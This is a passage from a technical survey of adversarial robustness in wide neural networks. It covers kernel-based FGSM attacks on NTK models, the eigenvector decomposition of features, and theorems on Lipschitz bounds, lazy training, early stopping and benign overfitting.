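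A more direct test is to change the training procedure while keeping the images and the task the same. If robustness improves with no loss of clean accuracy, the fragile solution was not the only accurate one. Li and colleagues did this with detailed labels, and Min and Vidal did it with modified units. Both results favour the implicit bias explanation, but the improvements so far are on small or simplified tasks.

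Ilyas and colleagues ran the opposite test, keeping the training method but altering the images to keep mainly the features that a robust network uses. Ordinary training on this "robustified" dataset gave some robust accuracy. The result does not show that vulnerability is independent of any particular training method, as they conclude, because removing fragile patterns would also help if gradient descent had merely preferred them to robust ones.

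Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which had no connection to the inputs, so no feature was useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. The networks were still fragile, at least on their training points. Fragility therefore does not require useful non-robust features, although they could still be its main source in networks trained on real images.

Varying a network's width is a good way to test whether superposition causes fragility. If networks are fragile because they have fewer dimensions than features, then widening a network while keeping the number of features fixed should make it more robust. The implicit-bias theorems instead predict fragility at every width.

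The cause may also differ from one adversarial example to another. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use non-robust features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Measuring how often each type occurs on ordinary images would show how much of the vulnerability comes from the data.

A kernel machine with a fixed kernel has no hidden units that training could turn towards class averages, so if it is fragile, it must have some other weakness. Non-robust features could be responsible, and Tsilivis and Kempe looked for them in the eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel. Implicit bias could also be a cause, since kernel regression without a ridge penalty produces the smallest-norm function that fits the data, and this bias could also lead to fragile solutions.

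## Attacking an infinitely wide network through its kernel

Because the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of an infinitely wide network stays fixed during training, a formula gives the network's average output at every stage. Tsilivis and Kempe used this formula to compute adversarial examples for these networks without training any. They also used it to split a network's output into parts that are easy to attack and parts that are harder.

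### The one-step attack

Suppose there are two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. After training for time t, the average output of the infinitely wide network is

f_t(x) = k(x, X)α_t, where α_t = K⁻¹(I − e^(−ηKt))Y.

The weights α_t do not depend on x, so the gradient has the same form as for any kernel machine:

∇f_t(x) = Σᵢ α_{t,i} ∇ₓk(x, xᵢ).

The network learns by regression, but an attack needs a classification loss. Tsilivis and Kempe therefore pass the output through the sigmoid function σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), treat the result as the probability of the positive class, and take the cross-entropy. Its gradient is

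∇ₓL = (σ(f_t(x)) − ŷ)∇f_t(x),

where ŷ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. Since σ always lies strictly between 0 and 1, the bracket is negative for positive examples and positive for negative ones. Its sign is therefore −y. FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so the size of the bracket has no effect, and the perturbation is

δ = −yε · sign(∇f_t(x)).

With more than two classes, a softmax replaces the sigmoid. Tsilivis and Kempe also derived attacks from a first-order expansion of the outputs, without a cross-entropy loss, and found little difference in practice.

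The attacker needs to know the architecture, the training set and roughly how long training lasted, but not the network's weights. The attacker doesn't need the true label either, and can use the sign of the model's own prediction for y. Computing the similarities is the most demanding step. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the matrix K has 3.6 billion entries and takes up about 14 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic.

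### A two-point example

Two training points and a simple network are enough to work through the attack by hand. The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units with random weights wᵢ. Each unit feeds into the output with a fixed random sign aᵢ, and training changes only the hidden weights:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x).

The gradient with respect to wᵢ is aᵢx/√m if unit i is on and zero if it is off. The dot product of two such gradients, summed over all units, is x · x′ times the share of units that are on for both inputs. In a very wide network this share is the probability that a random unit is on for both, which depends only on the angle θ between the inputs:

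k(x, x′) = (1/2 − θ/2π) x · x′.

The share is 1/2 for two inputs that point the same way, 1/4 for inputs at right angles and 0 for opposite inputs.

Let the training points be (1, 0) with label +1 and (0, 1) with label −1. Each has a similarity of 1/2 to itself and 0 to the other, so an exact fit gives them weights of +2 and −2.

The test point (0.866, 0.5) is at 30° to the positive training point and 60° to the negative one. Its similarities to them are 5/12 × 0.866 = 0.361 and 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.167. The score is 2 × 0.361 − 2 × 0.167 = 0.388, so the model correctly labels the test point +1.

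The gradient of the score at this point is about (1.05, −1.04), so the attack lowers the first coordinate by ε and raises the second by ε. With ε = 0.1 the point moves to (0.766, 0.6) and the score falls to 0.177. With ε = 0.183 both coordinates are 0.683. The point is then equally similar to the two training points and the score is zero, so any larger ε flips the prediction.

Training the output layer as well adds the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel to the similarity. With the usual scaling, the sum is

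k(x, x′) = ‖x‖‖x′‖ (2(π − θ)cos θ + sin θ)/π.

Each training point then has a similarity of 2 to itself and 0.318 to the other, which gives weights of about ±0.595. The test point's score is 0.393, almost the same as before. The prediction still flips at ε = 0.183 because, by symmetry, the decision boundary is still the line where both coordinates are equal.

This budget is about six times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. To first order, the attack needs a budget equal to the score divided by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. In two dimensions that norm is the sum of only two terms, each close to 1, so the estimate is 0.388/2.09 = 0.186. A gradient with the same Euclidean length, 1.48, spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values would have an ℓ1 norm of 82, the maximum for that length, and a change of 0.005 per value would be enough.

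The classes are also far apart in this example. The training points differ by 1 in each coordinate, and the test point's coordinates differ from each other by 0.366, so the attacker has to remove a large difference rather than many faint ones spread over thousands of pixels.

With this kernel, the gradient an attacker uses doesn't vanish just because the input is far from the training points, as it does with a Gaussian kernel with a short length scale. When both inputs have length 1, the similarity to a training point 60° away still has a gradient of length about 0.40. The score's gradient could still be small if the contributions of different training points cancel.

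### Robust accuracy of tangent kernels

The NTK is extremely fragile on images. On MNIST, the three-layer kernel of Tsilivis and colleagues has 98.46% clean accuracy but only 0.07% robust accuracy, or about seven of the 10,000 test images.

Tsilivis and colleagues' other baseline figures come from kernels fitted to distilled training sets, which here are smaller sets of images optimised to preserve clean accuracy. They tested these kernels with FGSM and describe the robust accuracy on the original datasets as similarly close to zero. "Layers" is the depth of the corresponding fully connected network, and the budgets are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

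| Test data | Layers | Training set | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 5,000 distilled images | 97.51% | 0.00% |
| MNIST | 7 | 30,000 distilled images | 98.23% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 1,000 distilled images | 48.45% | 2.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 5,000 distilled images | 52.48% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 10,000 distilled images | 54.04% | 0.10% |

FGSM is a weak attack, but its weakness hardly matters because the attack leaves so little accuracy. The CIFAR-10 kernels are poor classifiers even without an attack, and their robust accuracy falls further as their clean accuracy rises.

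Convolutional kernels did no better. They describe infinitely wide convolutional networks, in which each unit takes a small patch of the image as input. Tsilivis and colleagues fitted kernels with three, five and seven layers to distilled sets of 50 images per class, and all had 0% accuracy under FGSM. So did a kernel with one hidden convolutional layer and global average pooling, which averages the features over the whole image. These training sets are tiny, so the result is weaker evidence about convolutional kernels fitted to full datasets.

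The NNGP kernel, which describes an untrained network, may be somewhat less fragile than the NTK. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) compares the two on adversarial spheres, a synthetic problem whose classes lie on concentric spheres. Adversarial accuracy changes sharply once the training set reaches a certain size. The NTK approaches this transition more slowly than the NNGP kernel and is more affected by the adversarial effect. We can't infer from this how the NNGP kernel would perform on photographs at the usual budgets.

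A budget of 0.3 is too large to show whether the NTK is more or less robust than an ordinary MNIST network, which Carlini and Wagner fooled with an average change of 0.13 per pixel.

### Using the kernel to fool a network

If a wide network behaves like its kernel, adversarial examples computed from the kernel should also fool the network. Tsilivis and Kempe tested this with the same type of network as in the two-point example. They used widths of 1,000 and 10,000 and trained three networks on each dataset, starting from different random weights. The tasks were to recognise MNIST digits and to tell cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images of each vehicle.

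Tsilivis and Kempe chose the training conditions to stay close to the kernel regime. They initialized the hidden weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 and trained each network for 100,000 steps by gradient descent on the squared error, using the whole training set at every step and a learning rate of 0.01. To compare a network with the kernel formula at the same stage of training, they matched the two by hand at step 1,000 and assumed that time ran at a constant rate from there.

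At each stage they computed the loss gradient for the network and for the kernel, and measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction. On cars and aeroplanes, the cosine was roughly 0.86 to 0.96 throughout training. Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. On MNIST the agreement varied more, but the cosine stayed above about 0.7.

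If the cosine between the two gradients is 0.9, a small ℓ2 step along the kernel's gradient raises the network's loss by 90% as much as an equally long step along the network's own gradient. The percentage is about the same for a sign-based attack if the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed. In that case, the gradients' signs differ on about 14% of the pixel values, mostly ones that have little effect on the loss.

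The kernel's adversarial examples lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as the networks' own white-box FGSM examples did. On cars and aeroplanes at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy under both attacks eventually fell to 0% during training. The MNIST test at ε = 0.3 is less demanding, because the networks' robust accuracy was never above about 2%. With perturbations this large, even a poorly aligned gradient may be enough for a successful attack.

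An attacker who knows the training data and architecture could also train a copy of the network and attack the copy. Tsilivis and Kempe's method skips the training, and an attacker could in principle compute adversarial examples before the target network has been trained.

The experiment also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained from different random weights had very similar gradients, clustered around the kernel's. In the infinite-width limit, two networks with the same architecture and training set have the same average output, so they share harmful directions. Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that this could extend to networks of different depths, since the kernel of a deeper fully connected network is a fairly simple function of the kernel of a shallower one.

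This doesn't directly explain transfer between networks trained on different images, as in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment with two halves of MNIST. The kernel formula depends on the training images, so the explanation would apply there only if two samples from the same source gave nearly the same predictor.

The 0% result applies only to wide networks trained with small learning rates. The gradients of networks that leave the kernel regime may differ from those of the NTK at initialisation. Tsilivis and Kempe tested only shallow, fully connected networks here and call for a broader study of architectures, kernels and datasets.

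Another limitation is that they subtracted each network's initial output before measuring anything, because the kernel formula leaves it out. An attacker without the initial weights cannot do this for a real target. The initial output is small in this experiment because the initial weights are small, but it could matter more in networks with larger initial weights.

### Splitting the output by eigenvectors

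The kernel formula also allows a more detailed look at what the model uses to classify an image. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the eigenvectors of K, each of length 1, and λ₁, …, λₙ their eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives one number to every training image, so it describes a pattern across the training set. At the end of training the output is a sum of n parts,

f(x) = Σᵢ f⁽ⁱ⁾(x), where f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = λᵢ⁻¹ k(x, X)vᵢ vᵢᵀY.

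Tsilivis and Kempe call each part f⁽ⁱ⁾ a feature. The factor k(x, X)vᵢ measures how strongly the new image x matches the i-th pattern. The factor vᵢᵀY measures how much of the labels lies along that pattern, so a pattern unrelated to the labels contributes nothing, even if its eigenvalue is large.

In the two-point example with both layers trained, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues of about 2.32 and 1.68. The labels are +1 and −1, so the label vector is a multiple of the second eigenvector. The feature for the first eigenvector is therefore zero everywhere, and the whole prediction comes from the difference between the two training points.

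The gradient ∇f(x) is likewise the sum of the gradients ∇f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) of the individual features. Before the attack takes the sign, each feature's gradient therefore gives its contribution to the change in every pixel. Plotting one feature's gradient as an image shows which changes to the picture would affect that feature most.

Tsilivis and Kempe plotted these gradients for a CIFAR-10 car, using five fully connected and two convolutional kernels. The features with the largest eigenvalues looked similar for all seven kernels. The fourth feature seemed to represent the picture's dominant colour, and the fifth its horizontal edges. Many other features looked like random noise to a person, although some of these predicted the correct label.

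### Measuring each feature

To look for non-robust features, Tsilivis and Kempe treated every f⁽ⁱ⁾ as a classifier of its own. They measured two things on held-out images:

- usefulness, the feature's clean accuracy;
- robustness, its accuracy after an FGSM attack on that feature alone, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

A feature is useful if its accuracy is better than guessing, which means above 50% for cars and aeroplanes and above 10% for MNIST. Tsilivis and Kempe set a much lower standard for robustness, counting a feature as robust if an attack can't reduce its accuracy to zero. For cars and aeroplanes, a feature with 30% accuracy under attack would count as robust even though it does worse than guessing.

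They plotted the first 100 features of each kernel, using 10,000 training images for each task. On cars and aeroplanes, usefulness reached about 80%, but robustness did not go much above 60%. Many features were useful but had almost no accuracy under attack. These plots are more direct evidence of useful non-robust features than Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with relabelled images, because they identify particular functions that the model adds together. But they cover only the first 100 of 10,000 features, and only networks in the kernel regime.

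The MNIST figures are much lower, with both measures below about 30%, largely because of how the features are defined. For ten classes, vᵢᵀY is a fixed list of ten numbers, and the image determines only the number that multiplies the list. The feature predicts the class with the largest entry if the multiplier is positive and the class with the smallest entry if it is negative. Each feature can therefore predict only two of the ten digits, so its accuracy can't be much above 20%, however informative the pattern is.

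### Robust features have large eigenvalues

On both datasets and for all the kernels, the features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be the robust ones. The features' kernel norms may explain this. With two classes, f⁽ⁱ⁾ has kernel norm |vᵢᵀY|/√λᵢ, and the vector of its outputs on the training images has Euclidean length |vᵢᵀY|. For outputs of a given size, a feature with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore has a norm ten times larger.

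A larger norm allows the output to change more when the input changes slightly. It doesn't guarantee a larger change in the directions available to the attacker, so this argument explains a tendency rather than a strict rule.

A wide network also learns features with large eigenvalues first, because by time t it has fitted the fraction 1 − e^(−ηλᵢt) of feature i. At ηt = 0.05, for example, it has learned 99% of a feature with eigenvalue 100 but only 5% of a feature with eigenvalue 1. Wide networks therefore learn mostly robust features early in training and add fragile ones later.

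Tsilivis and Kempe think this explains the trade-off between accuracy and robustness during training. The later features make the model more accurate on clean images but also give the attacker more to exploit. The loss gradients changed accordingly, from coherent shapes early in training to near noise later. A ridge penalty also suppresses features with small eigenvalues, which fits Yadav and colleagues' finding that high penalties made kernel machines more robust but less accurate.

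An exact fit to the labels rules out this kind of selection because it includes every feature in full, even one that has a tiny eigenvalue and requires a very steep function to fit. The fully trained kernel machine could therefore be fragile because it fits these last details of the labels, and it might still classify well without them.

### Keeping only the robust features

Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the features by their accuracy under FGSM on a validation set. They then built a series of kernel machines from the r most robust features, keeping each feature unchanged from the original predictor. They attacked each new machine directly with FGSM and ten-step PGD, and tested it on adversarial examples made for the full kernel.

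On cars and aeroplanes this gave some robustness, which peaked at an intermediate number of features and fell as more were added. But on MNIST, Tsilivis and Kempe could not get reasonable clean accuracy without losing robustness. With up to 30 features, clean accuracy was only about 80%, far below that of a full NTK.

The way features combine may explain why MNIST is harder. With two classes, if every feature gives the right answer on an image under all allowed changes, their sum must too. With ten digits, this guarantee almost never applies, because each feature can predict only two of them. On a typical image, at least four fifths of the features would be wrong on their own, even without an attack. The sum gives the correct digit only because the errors of many features cancel out, and measuring how each feature responds to its own attack is a poor guide to how easily an attacker can stop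 them from cancelling.

Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the robust features of a standard model are unlikely to be enough for robust classification, and that some form of adversarial training seems necessary. In ordinary networks, adversarial training also changes the kernel, so the network isn't restricted to its initial features.

Their experiment does not rule out a robust predictor with the original kernel. It only keeps or drops each feature, and the kept features retain their coefficients from standard training. Combining the same features differently might give a more robust predictor, and so might ranking them by how they behave together rather than one at a time.

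## What has been proved about robustness in the kernel regime

Several theorems address whether every wide network trained in the kernel regime is fragile and what would make one robust, which experiments on a few datasets cannot show. Their conclusions differ because they rest on different assumptions about label noise, the length of training, the initial weights and the nonlinearity. Most of them concern regression, where the model predicts a number and is robust if a small input change hardly alters its output.

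### A lower limit on steepness

The Lipschitz constant of a function f, written Lip(f), is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the ℓ2 length of the input change that caused it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that any model that fits noisy data must have a large Lipschitz constant unless it has very many parameters. They consider n independent training examples with d-dimensional inputs and labels between −1 and 1, and they make three assumptions:

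- the model belongs to a family with p parameters of bounded size, and its output varies smoothly with them;
- the labels are noisy, so that even the best possible prediction has a mean squared error of σ² > 0;
- the inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average at almost every input, as it is for points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1.

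With high probability, every model in the family then satisfies

if (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − γ, then Lip(f) ≥ c · (γ/σ) · √(nd/p),

where c is constant apart from logarithmic factors. A training error below σ² means that the model has fitted some of the noise. Fitting n labels takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes roughly nd.

The proof first bounds the probability that one fixed function fits random labels of +1 and −1. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, isoperimetry keeps its output near the average, so it can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. The probability that it fits all n labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

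For MNIST, with n = 60,000 and d = 784, a model with 60,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of about 28, ignoring constants and logarithms. Lowering it to 1 would take 47 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke think the effective dimension of the digits is much lower, perhaps 15 to 150, which would lower the requirement to one to ten million parameters. They compare this with the adversarially trained MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, whose robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. They call the comparison highly speculative.

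The formal theorem is too weak to give useful numbers at this scale. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) works out explicit constants, which include a factor of 1/512 in the lower bound. For the model with 60,000 parameters, the bound is therefore at most about 0.05. The theorem also requires nγ² to be at least 4,096 · log(16/q), where q is the allowed probability of failure. With γ = 0.02 and q = 0.05, this requires at least 59 million training examples. The bound's scaling with n, d and p is therefore more informative than its numerical value.

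The law doesn't imply that kernel machines are fragile, since Bubeck and Sellke's example of a smooth model that fits every label is much like a kernel machine. The model is a sum of bumps of radius 1, one for each training point, with the point's label as its height. Random points on the unit sphere are nearly all about 1.41 apart, so the bumps don't interfere and the Lipschitz constant stays moderate. The model has n(d + 1) parameters if the positions of the training points count, just above the required nd. But it predicts zero for almost every new point on the sphere, so it is a poor classifier despite being smooth.

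A large Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that a model is fragile in practice, because it measures only the model's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a model can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. They also note that the law's conclusion would not apply if training stopped once the error reached the noise level. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to data that don't satisfy the isoperimetry assumption, but a lower bound can only show what robustness requires, not whether a particular model achieves it.

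### Random features and the choice of nonlinearity

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, took up that question for two models and got opposite answers. They measure the sensitivity of a trained model at a test input z,

S(z) = ‖z‖₂ · ‖∇f(z)‖₂.

To first order, a change to z of length r‖z‖₂ moves the output by at most r · S(z). Labels are about 1 in size, so a model is robust in their sense if S(z) stays bounded as the dimension d and the dataset grow. In the theorems on untrained networks, a change of relative size 1/√d was enough to flip the answer, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about √d, or 55 for CIFAR-10.

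The first model is a random-features model, a two-layer network whose k hidden units keep their random initial weights while training fits only the output layer:

f(x) = Σⱼ θⱼ φ(vⱼ · x).

Here φ is the nonlinearity. Training finds the smallest weights θⱼ that fit every label, so this is kernel regression without a ridge penalty. The theorem has these assumptions, with logarithmic factors left out:

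- the inputs have length √d and mean zero, and satisfy a condition equivalent to isoperimetry;
- the labels contain independent noise;
- k is much larger than both n and d, and n is much smaller than d^1.5;
- φ is smooth and nonlinear, and its slope φ′ has a nonzero average when its argument is a standard Gaussian.

The sensitivity is then at least a constant times n^(1/6), with high probability, however large k is. The universal law's bound of √(nd/k) shrinks towards zero as k grows, so it cannot rule out robustness when k is large. But n^(1/6) grows slowly and is only about 6 for 50,000 examples. The limit on n is also restrictive, since even without the logarithms it is about 22,000 for MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000, the limit without the logarithms is about 170,000.

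The average slope matters because it determines whether the features have a linear part. If a₁ is the average of φ′, each feature contains the term a₁(vⱼ · x), and together these terms add about a₁²(k/d) x · x′ to the kernel. The gradient of this addition with respect to x is a₁²(k/d) x′, which is the same at every x. A noisy label at one training point therefore changes the model's gradient at every input. For φ(u) = tanh(u), a₁ is about 0.61. For φ(u) = u², the positive and negative slopes cancel, so a₁ is zero and the theorem does not apply.

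The second model is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a two-layer network in which training changes only the hidden layer. The network has 2k hidden units, so p = 2kd, and the second half of the units starts as a copy of the first half with opposite output signs. This makes the initial output exactly zero. Bombari and colleagues assume that φ is even, meaning φ(−u) = φ(u), that kd is much larger than n, and that k grows no faster than d. They don't need noisy labels. If n is at most proportional to k, they prove that

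S(z) ≤ C · log k · √(nd/p)

with high probability, for some constant C. This matches the universal law up to logarithms, so the NTK model is robust almost as soon as the law allows. It also confirms a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj that some two-layer networks reach the limit, although for a slightly different measure of robustness.

Bombari and colleagues also computed sensitivities for models trained on 400 to 1,600 examples. On synthetic data, the sensitivity of both models levelled off with tanh as the number of units grew, but kept falling with u². For the NTK, the tanh plateau was about ten times higher. They found a similar difference on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. These experiments measured only gradients, so they don't show how many images an attack would have fooled.

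The positive result covers a narrow case. The bound is small only if n stays below k, and k can't grow faster than d, so the training set can contain at most about as many examples as an image has pixel values. Bombari and colleagues call the limit on k purely technical, but it excludes the infinitely wide networks whose kernels Tsilivis and colleagues attacked. An even φ also forces the trained model to give x and −x the same output, which could make it a poor classifier. The common ReLU nonlinearity isn't even and has an average slope of 1/2, so it lacks both helpful symmetries. However, the theorem on random features doesn't cover ReLU, because of its kink at zero.

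### Small movements from a fragile start

In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved a much stronger negative result for ReLU networks. Their network is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σₛ aₛ ReLU(wₛ · x),

with m hidden units, inputs of length 1, fixed random signs aₛ, and initial weight vectors whose entries are independent standard Gaussians. They define the lazy regime as the set of all networks in which no wₛ has moved further than C₀/√m from its starting point, for some constant C₀. Their main theorem requires a width between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24). For any given input x, with high probability over the initial weights, one gradient step of length proportional to 1/√d then flips the prediction of every network in the lazy regime.

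All these networks therefore have a robust error of at least 90% at a budget of about 1/√d, whatever the data. This holds for any training method, so even adversarial training can't help if the weights stay this close to their initial values.

Three estimates explain why such small movements leave the fragility in place:

1. The initial output is about 1 in size. Moving m weight vectors by C₀/√m each changes it by at most (1/√m) · m · C₀/√m = C₀, so it remains bounded.
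2. The initial gradient has a length of about √d. The movement of the weights changes it directly by at most C₀. It can also switch a unit on or off, but only if wₛ · x started within C₀/√m of zero, which is true of only about C₀√m of the m units. That is too few to cancel the gradient.
3. Over a distance of 1/√d, the gradient changes by much less than its own length, so the step keeps moving the output in the right direction.

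The distance to the decision boundary therefore remains about a constant divided by √d after training. With a million units and C₀ = 10, for example, fewer than 1% of the units can switch at a given input.

If the unspecified constants equal 1, no width satisfies both limits until d is about three million, which is far from real image sizes. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on MNIST zeros and ones, resized to between 25 and 784 pixels. They used networks of 1,000 to 100,000 units and stopped training if any unit left the lazy regime. Every network had a test error below 1%, and the smallest change that flipped a network's answer shrank roughly as 1/√d.

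They also trained networks adversarially, pulling the weights back whenever they moved too far. With 1,000 units and C₀ = 10, robust accuracy fell to zero once the perturbation was slightly longer than 5/√d, or 18% of the image's length at d = 784. With the perturbation length fixed at 0.2, the networks became completely robust to PGD once the weights were allowed to move slightly further than 25/√m. This is good evidence that leaving the lazy regime can help, at least on a very easy task.

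This theorem does not contradict the positive result for the NTK, because the two treat the initial network differently. Wang's team draws every unit independently, so the random initial function, with its steep gradient, remains part of the trained model. Bombari's team cancels that function by pairing the units, and cites earlier work showing that this cancellation is necessary for robustness after lazy training.

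A rough calculation also suggests that the initial network is the cause. To first order, the part of the output that training adds has a kernel norm of at most C₀. With the two-layer ReLU kernel, rotating a 784-pixel input by an angle of 1/√d changes this part by at most about 0.11 · C₀. For C₀ = 1, that is too little to change the sign of a score of 1. Tsilivis and Kempe's kernel formula also omits the initial output, so the theorem can't explain the near-zero robust accuracy of their kernels.

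### Early stopping against interpolation

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study wide networks that start from an output of exactly zero, and find that robustness depends on when training stops. The labels are Y = f\*(X) + ξ, where f\* is the true function, ξ is random noise with mean zero, and the inputs fill the cube [0, 1]^d without large gaps or concentrations. For a predictor f̂ and an ℓ2 budget r, they define the adversarial risk as

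R_A(f̂, f\*) = E[ max |f̂(x′) − f\*(X)|² over all x′ in the cube with ‖x′ − X‖₂ ≤ r ].

The average is over training sets and test inputs. At r = 0, this is the ordinary mean squared error. The target remains f\*(X) when the attacker moves the input, just as an altered photograph keeps its original label.

No method can do well for every possible f\*, so Hou's team restricts it to a Sobolev ball. This is a set of functions whose derivatives up to order s have a limited average size, with a definition that also covers fractional s. The minimax rate is the lowest worst-case risk that any method can guarantee over this set. Up to constant factors, it is

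r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

The second term is the usual error from learning f\* from n noisy examples. The first is the error caused by the attack, and it remains even with unlimited data. A function with s ≥ 1 typically changes by an amount proportional to r when its input moves by r, so the squared error is proportional to r². For rougher functions, with s < 1, the change can be as large as r^s. The two errors add, so an attack doesn't slow learning from examples.

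For example, if d = 5, s = 3 and n = 10,000, the second term is 0.0066. A budget of 0.05 adds 0.0025, so noise and limited data are the main difficulty. A budget of 0.2 adds 0.04, so the attack is the main difficulty.

Hou and colleagues show that the rate can be reached by using kernel ridge regression and then replacing the result with the nearest function in the Sobolev ball. For s ≤ d/2 they also remove that function's high-frequency part, with a cutoff that depends on r. They need to know r in this case because f\* may be unbounded and no single predictor can achieve the rate for every budget.

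They then prove that ordinary training can reach the same rate. The functions in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of their ReLU NTK are exactly the Sobolev functions with s = (d + 1)/2, and the two norms agree up to constant factors. For any f\* with s > d/2, stopping gradient flow at time

t\* = n^((d+1)/(2s+d))

gives an adversarial risk within a constant factor of the minimax rate. A sufficiently wide network does as well as its kernel. Stopping early leaves components with small eigenvalues mostly unfitted. In the example, t\* is about 150. Because Hou and colleagues average the training loss over the n examples, that is long enough to fit 63% of a component with eigenvalue 66 but only 1.5% of one with eigenvalue 1. The predictor's norm then stays bounded on average, which limits how much its output can change within a distance r.

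If training continues forever, the predictor fits every label exactly. Hou and colleagues assume Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a bounded f\*, and let the budget rₙ vary with n in such a way that n·rₙ^d tends to infinity. They prove that the risk is eventually at least

D · log(n·rₙ^d),

where D > 0 depends on σ, d and the bound on f\*. The risk therefore grows without limit.

About n·r^d training points lie within the attacker's reach of a typical test input, and the predictor reproduces the noisy label at each of them. The attacker can move the input to the point with the largest noise. If σ = 0.3, the largest of 100 noise values is about 0.75 on average, and the largest of 10,000 is about 1.16. The error caused by the attack therefore grows without bound as training data is added, though slowly. The argument relies only on the NTK's exact fit, so it applies equally to a Gaussian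 or Laplacian kernel machine that fits every noisy label.

The same kind of bound holds after finite training, once t exceeds n^(1 + 6/d), which is about 630 million in the example. For t between 150 and 630 million, the theorems guarantee neither robustness nor fragility.

Overfitting is benign when a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts new data well. Haas and colleagues showed that adding a small, extremely narrow Laplacian kernel to the NTK makes this possible in a fixed dimension. The resulting predictor is smooth apart from a thin spike at each training point. A random test input almost never lands on a spike, so the ordinary error tends to zero as n grows, but an attacker can move an input onto one. Hou and colleagues prove that the adversarial risk still grows at least as fast as log(n·rₙ^d). Spikes this thin could also be hard for PGD to find, because the gradient outside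 them contains little information about where they are.

In their experiments, adversarial risk first fell during training and then rose. They computed the exact NTK predictor for a noisy sine curve, a five-dimensional synthetic problem and a medical dataset with ten variables, using budgets of up to 0.05. The risk rose sharply late in training on the one-dimensional sine curve, but levelled off at a high value on the other two datasets. That is unsurprising, since a ball of radius 0.05 in five dimensions contains on average less than one training point until the training set reaches about 600,000 points. They also tried randomised smoothing, which combines the model's predictions at many noisy copies of the input. It kept the risk stable on the sine curve but worked poorly on the other two datasets.

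These results don't apply easily to images. With d = 3,072, the condition s > d/2 requires f\* to have more than 1,536 derivatives. The divergence theorem needs many training points near each test input, but even for r = 0.5 the factor r^d is about 10^(−925). Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only for a fixed dimension and infinitely wide networks. Early stopping would not have made Tsilivis and Kempe's MNIST networks robust, because they had almost no robust accuracy at any stage of training.

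### Noise in weak directions

When the dimension grows with the dataset, label noise can harm robustness even if the attacker cannot reach any training point. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved this for linear regression with more parameters than examples. The true function is x · θ, and the learned weights θ̂ are the smallest that fit all n noisy labels. Under conditions that make the overfitting benign, and if the noise is not too small, the ordinary risk tends to zero as n grows. But the adversarial risk tends to infinity for any attack budget r > 0, even though θ itself has bounded length and is robust.

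Suppose the inputs have a few strong directions, which carry the signal, and a million weak ones with a variance of one millionth each. The weak parts of two training inputs are nearly perpendicular and have a length of about 1. To fit n = 1,000 labels with a noise variance of σ² = 0.1, the model can fit each label's noise using the weak part of the corresponding input. This adds nσ² = 100 to the squared length of θ̂. On a new input, the fitted noise causes a squared error of only 100/1,000,000 = 0.0001. But an attacker who can move the input a distance of 0.1 can move it along the part of θ̂ that fits the noise and cause a squared error of 0.1² × 100 = 1.

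Without noise, the fitted weights are a projection of the true weights and can't be longer, so the model is as robust as the true function. Hao and Zhang conclude that fitting noise causes the fragility. But Hou and colleagues note that Donhauser and colleagues showed interpolation can harm robustness in high-dimensional regression even with noiseless labels, although Hao and Zhang consider that effect mild.

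In Hao and Zhang's setting, under further conditions, no ridge penalty makes both the ordinary and the adversarial risk small. Their setting allows part of the signal to lie in weak directions, so a penalty strong enough to remove the noise also removes useful signal. Early stopping, which acts much like a ridge penalty, can still succeed for a smooth function in a fixed dimension because such a function has little signal in those directions.

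Hao and Zhang also report a similar result for two-layer networks in the kernel regime. Hou and colleagues object that its assumptions about the true function effectively reduce the NTK to a linear model, so the result tells us less about nonlinear networks than it appears to.

### Symmetry and size

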